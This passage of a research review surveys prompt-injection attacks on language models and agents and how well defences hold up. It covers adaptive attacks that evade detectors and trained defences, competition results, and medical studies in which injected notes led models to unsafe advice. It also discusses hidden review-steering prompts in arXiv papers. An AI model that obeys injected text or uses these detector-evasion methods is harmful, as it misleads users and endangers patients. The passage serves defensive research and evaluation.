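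An attacker trained with reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and in 98% of cases against RPO, compared with 96% for gradient search. DataSentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the same attacker evaded it every time. It also made the model do a different classification task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defence. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that 2% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, but model-guided search raised this to 96%.

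Nasr and colleagues also ran the model-guided search on 80 AgentDojo cases with other models. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks Gemini completed with each defence:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeating the request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
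| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in three quarters of cases. PIGuard gave Gemini the most protection and also nearly halved the number of tasks it completed. (The figures for ProtectAI leave out goals that its detector made impossible, which may explain why it seems to make GPT-5 Mini less safe.)

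Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against these texts, because the action seems to serve the request. A detector would have to flag many ordinary workplace instructions to catch them.

Automated scoring can mislead both attackers and defenders. In the StruQ tests, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but achieved nothing useful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

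People did better than the automated search on the 29 combinations of model, defence and task that both attempted. The participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. The comparison favours people, because many of them worked on each combination and the search had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75%.

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar systems because these systems fix their plan in advance, and in most of the chosen cases the attack was bound to fail against such a plan. Their results are therefore not evidence against those systems.

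### Fooling a detector and an agent at once

An attacker who faces a detector has two goals: the agent must obey the injected text and the detector must pass it. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, combined the two goals in a version of GCG that lowers this loss:

L = α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect

L_attack is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, and L_detect is low when the detector is likely to label the text harmless. Suppose α is 0.5. A string that controls the agent well (L_attack = 0.2) but is likely to be flagged by the detector (L_detect = 4.0) has a loss of 2.1. A string that does moderately well on both (L_attack = 1.0, L_detect = 0.5) has a loss of 0.75, so the search ranks it higher.

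Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences on agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions. Without defences, the original attacks succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Most defences lowered these rates, and one reduced the rate on Vicuna to 12%. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded in more than half the cases against every defence. A trained detector that caught 61% of the original attacks caught only 1% of the adaptive ones on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

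Much of this success came from adapting the attack to the defence. Against a perplexity filter on Vicuna, strings from ordinary GCG succeeded in 24% of cases, and strings optimised to look more probable succeeded in 76%. Against paraphrasing on Llama, adapting the attack raised the success rate from 8% to 54%. Testing a defence only with a strong general attack can therefore miss most of its weakness.

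These attackers had full access to small models that were already old, and Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone.

### Google's tests of Gemini

Google runs adaptive attacks on successive versions of Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes tests in which a planted text had to make the model pass on private information, such as the user's passport number. The attacker did not know the number or the conversation that contained it, so the researchers developed each text on one set of invented conversations and measured its success on 500 others. Creating a highly successful text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

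They then tested eight defences with three kinds of search, giving 24 combinations. In 16 of them, an attack developed against the defended model did at least as well as one developed without the defence. In the other eight it did worse, perhaps because the defended model's responses were less useful for guiding the search. Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack.

Google next trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. On a set of texts developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New searches against Gemini 2.5 gave a less reassuring result:

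| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training almost stopped beam search, which adds random tokens to an instruction. It helped much less against TAP and actor-critic, which use language models to write readable text. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be one reason TAP still succeeded so often with the calendar.

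### Public competitions

Competitions show what many people can achieve by trial and error. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Indirect injections worked better than direct ones. When the goal was to obtain confidential information, they succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 7.8% for direct ones. On a subset of the data, a single query was enough to produce 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. Ten queries were enough to produce nearly all of them on most models.

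A later competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, focused on instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. One scenario was close to an attack on an answer, because the agent had to mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary the user had asked for.

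Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The relative difference is smaller when measured by scenario. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Claude in 13 (35%).

Some attacks worked in other scenarios and on other models with very little change. One template, with small variations, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

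### Tests of newer models

The organisers have repeated the Arena several times, most recently in August 2026 according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By autumn 2026, attacks collected there succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether these low rates meant the problem was solved.

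Kurakin and colleagues used teams of AI agents to search for injections that worked. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the goal was to make the model perform a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a health measurement during a conversation about tutoring. They chose harmless goals because a model may refuse a plainly malicious action even after the injection has misled it. This choice also makes the test more relevant to attacks through documents, which can have goals that don't look malicious, such as telling a clinician that a common painkiller is safe.

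Gemini 4 Argon, without the safeguards Google places around it, resisted the attack in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries and in 66% with the full budget. Nasr and colleagues' search had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro in every case, typically after 13 queries. The tests differ, but the newer model withstood a more capable attacker for far more queries, so resistance has probably improved a great deal. Kurakin and colleagues found much lower resistance in three capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash.

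Injections in web pages also succeed much more often when attackers can adapt them. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested injections found mostly on real websites on agents that browse the web for a user. An attack could aim to change the agent's answer as well as its actions. Unchanged, the injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When software could revise each one up to 64 times using feedback from the agent, they succeeded in 30.66% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% with GPT-5.5 and 78.81% to 95.41% with five other models.

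A failed attack may only show that the attacker was weak. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports an adaptive attack that never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries. But the web-page attacks broke the same model in nearly a third of tasks when given 64 attempts per task. The tasks were different, and the attacker in the 900 queries used GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model. The same kind of attacker needed at most 50 queries to find a text that always defeated the strongest prompt defence tested on GPT-4.1-mini.

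Improvements in a model's resistance to attack can also disappear in the next version. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks, including requests that tried to persuade the model in a single message. These persuasive requests succeeded in 3.00% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% on its update, Fable 5.1.

### How small chances add up

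A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that halves the chance per attempt to 0.5% lowers this to about 39%, but the attacker can raise it back to about 63% by making 200 attempts.

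Real attempts are not fully independent, and the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. It overestimates the risk if some cases are much harder to attack than others. Suppose every attack fails on half of a hospital's notes, and each attempt on the rest succeeds 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts on a randomly chosen note is only 43%.

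The Arena results suggest differences of this kind. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. Uneven effort across scenarios may explain some of the gap.

An attacker also gains less from repeating a prompt than from trying a new one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) measured this on a very small open model that was easy to mislead. The model's estimated chance of obeying at least once in ten attempts was 99.6% with varied prompts and 93.6% with one prompt repeated.

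The formula underestimates the risk if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. Against DataSentinel, Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker failed almost completely at first, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly improved them. Successful texts can also be reused. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker may need hundreds of attempts to mislead a system about one patient, but only one or two to mislead it about the next.

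### What limited attackers and partial defences change

Developers can object that real attackers have fewer attempts and less information than these researchers. Dziemian and colleagues agree that their rates are an upper limit for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Someone who sends a doctored letter to a hospital doesn't normally see the question put to the model or its answer.

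But attackers can practise on other models. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Practising on a weak model is much less useful. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. This gives little protection to a strong commercial model that anyone can pay to query. Keeping the defence secret helps only a little. With Llama-3.3-70B, the search by Nasr and colleagues defeated the MELON defence in 76% of cases without information about how MELON worked and in 95% with it.

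The case for combining defences is stronger. When Google added a warning against revealing private information to Gemini 2.5, placing it after the retrieved text, TAP's success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had held the rate on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, so most of the benefit came from the warning rather than the training. But the warning names the one thing the attacker wanted, and Google's researchers suspect that it fits their simple test too closely. It would also get in the way when a user wants to share private data. A hospital would find it hard to write a similar warning against every wrong answer about a drug. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

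A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still stop less persistent attackers. In the human competition, 11.1% of attempts against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. By the formula above, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 69% without MELON and 4% with it. Over 500 attempts, the probability with MELON would rise to about 87%.

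The attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with spotlighting, and from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard. Each comparison used a single task, and participants could choose how much effort to spend on it, so these figures don't prove that the defences made the model less safe, but they are a reason for a hospital to measure a defence's benefit on its own system before relying on it.

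## Simulation studies with medical and other safety-critical documents

In medical simulations, researchers add an attacker's text to a clinical case and record what the model recommends. They count wrong answers about patients, which is the outcome that matters for the ibuprofen question. Most of the adaptive tests instead measure unwanted actions, such as sending an email or calling a tool.

### Questions altered on the way to the model

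Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In each of 12 scenarios, the attacker tried to make the model recommend an unsuitable treatment. The mildest was red ginseng for diabetes, and one of the worst was thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. When the patient asked for treatment, the researchers' software added hidden text to the message. The attack counted as successful if the model's next reply contained the unsafe recommendation.

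The researchers ran each scenario three times on each model, which gave 108 conversations with an attack, and ran another 108 without one. The attack succeeded in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%). It worked every time on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and in 30 of 36 conversations on Claude 3 Haiku. After the patient asked about safety, the models still made the unsafe recommendation in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. The attack did not cause all of these recommendations, because in the opioid scenarios the models made mildly inappropriate recommendations at that point in 10 of 36 conversations without an attack.

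The published success rates for two levels of harm appear to be swapped. The scenario table lists four scenarios of high harm and five of extremely high harm, which should give 36 and 45 conversations, but the text reports 45 and 36. The six failed attacks show which is right. Claude 3 Haiku resisted three times in the thalidomide scenario (extremely high harm) and three times when the attacker wanted an opioid for a cough (high harm). The corrected rates are:

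- Moderate harm: 27/27 = 100%
- High harm: 33/36 = 91.7%
- Extremely high harm: 42/45 = 93.3%

These figures don't show whether models resist more when the advice is more dangerous, because the attacks in the most dangerous scenarios used invented studies and guidelines, while the others used text tailored to the patient's complaint.

Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three flagship models, this time adding the hidden text to the patient's first message. The attack succeeded all five times on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four times on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models recommended thalidomide without an attack. The runs show that these models could give life-threatening advice, but five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

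The attack in this study relies on code that changes messages in transit, such as a malicious browser extension, rather than on a poisoned document. Showing users the complete query before they send it would not help if the code changes it afterwards. We also can't tell from the results how often the same text would work if it were placed in a discharge note.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) also left the documents, which were real patient notes, unchanged and put malicious instructions in the prompt. GPT-4o's rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 1.0% to 61.2%, and its rate of recommending vaccines fell from 88.1% to 6.5%. The rate for dangerous combinations rose from 3.0% to 86.0% with Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 2.5% to 11.4% with PMC-Llama 13B, an older medical model. Yang and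 colleagues think the attack had less effect on PMC-Llama because it was bad at following instructions of any kind, so its low rate is not a sign of safety.

### Instructions hidden in scans

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test on medical images, using models from 2024. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancer and included CT scans, microscope slides and photographs of skin. The researchers added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before. They report 594 attacks on four models, although the sample sizes given with the rates below add up to 509.

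| Model | Missed the cancer, no attack | Missed the cancer, with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Against GPT-4o and Reka Core, pale or tiny text, which a person could easily overlook, worked about as well as large, clear text. With pale text, Claude 3 Opus missed the cancer in 14% of cases, a lower rate than with no attack, probably because the study used so few images.

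Clusmann and colleagues tried three defences: telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first answer, and doing both. None worked on Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical instruction reduced the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

The user only asked the model to describe the image, which may have made the attack easier. Chen, Tsai and colleagues later found that instructions on a page often failed when the user had asked a clear question. All 18 patients had cancer, so the test can't show whether a defence would make the model report cancer in healthy people.

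### Separating severe harm from any harm

An attack that makes a model slightly misstate a study's findings is less serious than one that sends a stroke patient home. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, present a benchmark that scores each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic). A score of 2 means that the answer could mislead someone, and 3 means that it could cause serious harm. They report two rates:

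- ASR₂, the share of attacked cases in which the answer scores 2 or more
- CHER₃, the *clinical harm event rate*, the share in which it scores 3 or more

Suppose that 45 of 100 attacked answers score 2 and another 15 score 3 or 4. ASR₂ is then 60% and CHER₃ is 15%. A defence that turned every severe error into a moderate one would leave ASR₂ at 60% but lower CHER₃ to zero.

Only 1,226 of MPIB's 9,697 items contain an attack, 644 in the query and 582 in a document. The main results use a held-out tenth of the items, which includes 67 query attacks and 64 document attacks. Lee, Jang and Choi tested these 131 attacks on 13 models in five settings (no defence and four defences), which gives 8,515 judgments. For each model and setting, a single case changes the rate for its type of attack by about 1.5 percentage points.

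One document attack used a study which found that home visits and phone calls helped tuberculosis patients keep to their treatment. A forged editor's note told clinicians not to recommend either. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the note, while the larger Qwen-2.5-72B pointed out that the note contradicted the study.

These are the results for four of the models without a defence:

| Model | Query attack, ASR₂ | Query attack, CHER₃ | Document attack, ASR₂ | Document attack, CHER₃ |
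|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6% | 65.7% | 53.1% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

Document attacks caused severe harm much less often than query attacks, but the two groups cover different topics, so the comparison doesn't show that poisoned documents are less dangerous. Of the 644 query attacks in the full set, 600 concern emergencies, while 548 of the 582 document attacks concern guidelines and research evidence. A wrong answer in an emergency is more likely to cause severe harm, wherever the attacker's text appears.

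The benchmark also gives the poisoned document directly to the model, so its results leave out the search.

### How much depends on the judge

Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, scored the answers, and only 72.8% of its judgments were in a valid format. The main results count the invalid ones as severe harm. This is a cautious choice, but it can decide the result. For Meditron-7B, the judge gave valid scores for only eight of the 67 query attacks, and seven of those answers were severely harmful:

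| How the 59 invalid judgments count | CHER₃ for Meditron-7B |
|---|---|
| As severe harm | 66/67 = 98.5% |
| Not at all | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| As no severe harm | 7/67 = 10.4% |

Changing the judge can affect the results even more. The main judge rated 59.7% of Qwen-2.5-72B's answers to query attacks as severely harmful, counting only valid judgments. Two other judges, Qwen-2.5-32B and Mixtral-8x7B, rated none as severely harmful. Two physicians agreed with each other 97.3% of the time on whether an answer was severely harmful, but Lee, Jang and Choi acknowledge that this doesn't validate the automated judge.

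The absolute rates are therefore not reliable estimates of how often patients would be harmed. The ranking of models is somewhat more stable. For severe harm from documents, the ranking's correlation with the original was 0.86 when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, but only 0.46 with Qwen-2.5-32B. Document attacks also produced a larger share of moderate harm than query attacks under all three methods of prompting the main judge and counting its results.

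A small additional test included GPT-5.5. Its severe harm rate was 62.7% for query attacks and zero for document attacks. Of its 64 answers to document attacks, 26 (40.6%) counted as at least moderately harmful and the judge classified 52 (81.2%) as refusals, so at least 14 seem to have counted as both.

MPIB's defences were a stricter system prompt, a small model that rewrote the user's query, another that cleaned the retrieved documents, and a combination of rewriting and cleaning. None reduced the severe harm rate for query attacks below 50.7% on any of the 13 models. The combined defence lowered Meditron-70B's severe harm rate for document attacks from 53.1% to 37.5%, but the model's refusals of harmless questions rose from 16.0% to 33.6%. Cleaning the documents raised the severe harm rate of another medical model, MMed-Llama-3-8B, from 64.1% to 75.0%. Rewriting sometimes made Llama-3.1-8B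 less safe because the rewritten query lost the patient's details but kept the attacker's instruction.

### Notes that persuade instead of instruct

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested attacks on two systems in which several AI agents discuss a patient before deciding. MDAgents assigns each case to a single agent or a team, depending on how complex the case is. In MedAgents, specialist agents discuss every case until they agree. The researchers built both systems and a single-model version with Qwen3.8-27B, and also built MDAgents and the single-model version with Llama-3.3-70B.

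The researchers used 591 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination. For each question, they picked a wrong option at random and added a passage supporting it to the end of the patient's record. They counted only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, and an attack succeeded if the system changed its answer to the chosen wrong option.

Two of their eight attacks give the model instructions, while the other six try to persuade it. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against MDAgents, with no defence and with PromptArmor, the best existing defence overall:

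| Added passage | Qwen, no defence | Qwen, PromptArmor | Llama, no defence | Llama, PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore earlier instructions | 57.6% | 1.9% | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| Instruction to play a role | 6.6% | 1.1% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| Gradual transition to the wrong answer | 19.7% | 16.7% | 49.9% | 32.0% |
| Invented study | 23.7% | 20.1% | 74.6% | 54.9% |
| Consensus of specialists | 38.3% | 32.4% | 53.4% | 43.5% |
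| Alert from hospital software | 23.9% | 13.8% | 34.7% | 21.4% |
| Opinion of one specialist | 6.2% | 0.8% | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Appeal to logic | 38.1% | 33.3% | 41.8% | 33.3% |

PromptArmor removed nearly all the instructions but missed most of the persuasive passages. It searches for injected text, and a note reporting what specialists recommend resembles something a clinician would write. It flagged none of the attacks in MPIB's documents or in MedMisBench, another test set from 2026, which adds misleading context such as invented rules to medical exam questions.

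Discussion between agents did not reliably reduce attack success. With Llama, attacks succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%). With Qwen, the rates were 26.8% for MDAgents, 28.7% for the single model and 21.7% for MedAgents. In MDAgents with Llama, most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer for about one in five records without an attack and for almost two thirds of records under attack. RobustRAG's vote protects an answer because each forged passage can affect only one vote, but the agents here all read the same forged passage, so it can affect every vote.

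For the attacks that succeeded, Sakib and colleagues then asked the same model whether the patient's findings supported the injected passage. Qwen and Llama rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of these cases. The models could usually apply enough medical knowledge to identify the passage as wrong, but they didn't do so when it was part of the record.

### Checking each judgment against the patient's findings

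Their defence makes this separate check part of the system. After the system has given an answer, the check works as follows:

1. A small language model labels each sentence in the record as a finding or a judgment. Findings include symptoms, test results and the patient's medical history. Judgments include diagnoses, recommendations and instructions.
2. A larger model decides whether any judgment supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
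3. Otherwise, the larger model checks every judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge. It doesn't see the system's answer, and its prompt tells it to ignore who made the claim.
4. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

In one example, a newborn exposed to HIV needed the drug zidovudine. An injected note claimed that experts recommended only reassurance, and MDAgents changed its answer to match. The evidence check deleted the note because the findings didn't support it, but kept a true statement that the mother's detectable viral load put the baby at high risk. MDAgents then recommended zidovudine again.

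These are the attack success rates for all eight attacks combined:

| Defence | MDAgents, Qwen | MedAgents, Qwen | MDAgents, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 21.7% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 11.4% | 61.1% |
| Repeating the task | 25.7% | 19.5% | 55.5% |
| Delimiters | 27.8% | 18.4% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | 18.3% | 13.4% | 37.0% |
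| PromptArmor | 15.0% | 9.9% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | not tested | not tested | 54.7% |
| Evidence check | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

The evidence check changed accuracy by less than one percentage point when there was no attack. Replacing the ordinary Llama model with Meta-SecAlign lowered the accuracy of MDAgents from 81.4% to 61.9%. Whenever PromptGuard 2 or DataSentinel flagged a record, the system gave no answer.

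PromptArmor was still better than the evidence check against direct instructions. With Llama, the two attacks that give instructions succeeded about 15% of the time against the evidence check and 2.3% of the time against PromptArmor. A hospital could reasonably use both, though Sakib and colleagues did not test the combination.

The evidence check also worked on the other two benchmarks. On the three parts of MedMisBench, it reduced attack success against MDAgents with Qwen from 25.5–36.1% to 3.8–5.4%. It was less effective on MPIB, where models write their answers freely. Across all 582 document attacks, the share of answers that were at least moderately harmful fell from 26.5% to 14.1% with Qwen. Severe harm fell from 10.0% to 2.1% with Llama.

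### Attacks on the evidence check

Sakib and colleagues designed three attacks that assume the attacker knows how the check works, each aimed at a different step. In one, the attacker presents a recommendation as a finding so that the first step mislabels it. In another, the attacker argues against the other options without naming the preferred one. In the last, the attacker claims that someone has already verified the recommendation against the findings. On 100 exam questions with Qwen, these attacks succeeded 19% to 52% of the time without the defence and 3% to 14% with it.

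They also tested an adaptive attacker, a language model that received the system's answer after each attempt and could rewrite the passage up to five times. It succeeded in 54% to 84% of cases without the defence and 27% to 35% with it. These rates would probably rise with more attempts. The attacker had no information about how the defence worked, and nobody has yet shown what an adaptive attacker with that information could do.

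Most failures occurred when the larger model accepted a false judgment. In cases where the original attack had succeeded, the first step labelled the injected text correctly in 97%. The second step sent 96% of those cases on for checking, and the third then rejected the text in 87%. If these three shares can be multiplied, the check removes the attack in about 81% of cases where it had originally succeeded.

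When Sakib and colleagues removed the step that separates findings from judgments, the injected note was treated as evidence for its own claim. The attack citing a consensus of specialists then succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with 10% with the step in place.

The check can also delete true statements. To measure this, they added notes that looked like the attacks but supported the right answer. These are the accuracy rates for MDAgents with Qwen:

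| Questions | No added note | True note | True note and evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing examination | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Hardest part of MedMisBench | 37% | 83% | 52% |

On the hardest questions, the check removed about two thirds of the benefit of the true note. The losses were mostly on questions the model couldn't answer without help. This is a serious drawback in a hospital, because a specialist's letter is most useful when it contains information the model lacks. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checking model access to trusted clinical sources.

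On exam records without added text, the check intervened in about 1% of cases and changed 0.2% of correct answers. These rates could be higher in practice, because a real discharge note is longer and may contain many more judgments. Sakib and colleagues estimate that the check costs about $2 per 1,000 exam records, but it could cost more for discharge notes because the first step makes a separate call for every sentence.

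### When the finding itself is false

The evidence check would not catch the false sentence "The patient stopped taking warfarin last month". The sentence reports an event in the patient's care, so the check would count it as a finding and use it as evidence that ibuprofen was safe. Sakib and colleagues say that altered findings are outside the defence's scope and need checking at their source.

The check does cover some other false sentences. The advice in the Mount Sinai test to drink cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus is a judgment, so the model could compare it with the patient's condition. A forged note that a haematologist recommends ibuprofen would also be a judgment, and the drug list would contradict it as long as the list still included warfarin.

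False details are a problem even when nobody adds an instruction. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Omar and colleagues, who planted invented clinical details in prompts. Models elaborated on these details in 50% to 82% of cases. This doesn't always lead to harmful advice, but it shows that models often accept false details without question.

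Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, note that injected instructions could enter a hospital's system through imported notes and outside documents. They propose four layers of defence: controlling who can use the model, screening its input, restricting its output and tool calls, and having a person approve important actions such as changes to a patient's record. The false sentence about warfarin would probably get past all four, since even the approval step doesn't cover the model's answers.

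### Looking for traces inside the model

An attack can also make a model leave something out, which may be hard to notice in a fluent summary. Hauke and colleagues tried to detect such attacks from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They used a second model, a verbaliser, to translate the activations for each word or piece of a word into a short English description. A judge then looked for signs of manipulation in these descriptions and, separately, in the answer. The judge never saw the original document, so the injected text couldn't mislead it directly.

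They tested Gemma-3-27B on 50 real discharge summaries and 19 of the medical images from Clusmann and colleagues' study. One attack made the model leave out the patient's illnesses, and the other made it recommend a particular blood-pressure drug. The attacker's text was either a fake style guide or a forged system message. The table shows how often the judge detected each attack:

| Attack | Text, from activations | Text, from answer | Images, from activations | Images, from answer |
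|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission, style guide | 98% | 4% | 95% | 21% |
| Omission, forged message | 90% | 2% | 79% | 32% |
| Drug, style guide | 78% | 24% | 95% | 53% |
| Drug, forged message | 14% | 0% | 79% | 21% |

The method was worst at detecting the most effective attack. The forged message made Gemma recommend the attacker's drug for all 50 discharge summaries, but the judge detected only seven of these cases from the activations. On Llama-3.3-70B, it detected the same attack in 12% of cases, no more often than it raised false alarms on clean documents. It detected the omission attacks on Llama much more often, in 98% and 100% of cases.

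The comparison with the answers may overstate the need for the activations. Two physicians who read the answers without the documents also missed almost all the omissions. But a clinician who compared the summary with the discharge note might well notice that a kidney cancer was missing. Software could make the same comparison, although it would have to read the injected text, which might mislead it.

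On clean cases, the judge flagged the activations for at most one of 50 documents or one of 19 images with Gemma. Because real attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 2% would mean that most alarms were false. The judge's prompt also described the kinds of attack in the test, and Hauke and colleagues did not try attacks designed to evade the method. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the verbaliser must produce a description for every word or piece of a word in the answer.

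None of these tests used a false finding. When the model reads the false sentence about warfarin, its activations might show only that it is inferring that the patient no longer takes the drug.

### Legal, financial, aviation and industrial documents

The medical success rates may not hold for other documents. Some experiments outside medicine show similar attacks are possible, but they measure different things. Pintore and colleagues altered invoices so that models gave chosen answers such as "Try later", not plausible false amounts. Chang and colleagues poisoned collections on several subjects, including finance, mainly to test whether a search would return the planted text. In one scenario of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the agent had to hide an email about a contract deadline, which resembles an omission attack on a legal document.

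The evidence check could work elsewhere only if a document contains facts that can be used to test its judgments. An aircraft maintenance record might give the measured length of a crack and state that the part is safe to fly. A model could check that statement against the measurement and the manufacturer's limit. If an attacker changed the measurement, the check would fail for the same reason as with warfarin, and someone would have to inspect the part again.

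A contract is harder to check because its wording creates the obligation. If an attacker changes a payment deadline from 30 days to 90, the rest of the contract might not contradict the new deadline. The same is true of a changed pressure limit in an industrial manual. Software can catch these changes by comparing the document with a signed original or one supplied by the manufacturer, if the attacker can't alter that copy too.

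Tests in these fields would also need their own measures of harm. MPIB's scale distinguishes a misleading answer from one that could seriously injure a patient. A comparable scale for maintenance manuals would distinguish an unnecessary repair from a missed defect that could cause a crash. A scale for invoices could record how much money went to the wrong account and whether the company could recover it.

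## Evidence from real documents and deployed systems

In the simulations, researchers wrote the attacker's text. Since 2025, journalists and researchers have also found such text in documents other people wrote for their own purposes, mainly research papers and résumés.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review papers before accepting them. Some reviewers hand this work to a language model, so an author may be able to influence the review by hiding an instruction in the paper. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only': Researchers hide AI prompts in papers* reported such instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The authors hid the text by making it white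 or extremely small.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for phrases that such instructions were likely to contain and found 18 papers:

| What the hidden text asked for | Papers |
|---|---|
| A positive review, sometimes with no criticism at all | 10 |
| A recommendation to accept the paper | 3 |
| Both | 2 |
| A review that follows a detailed outline | 3 |

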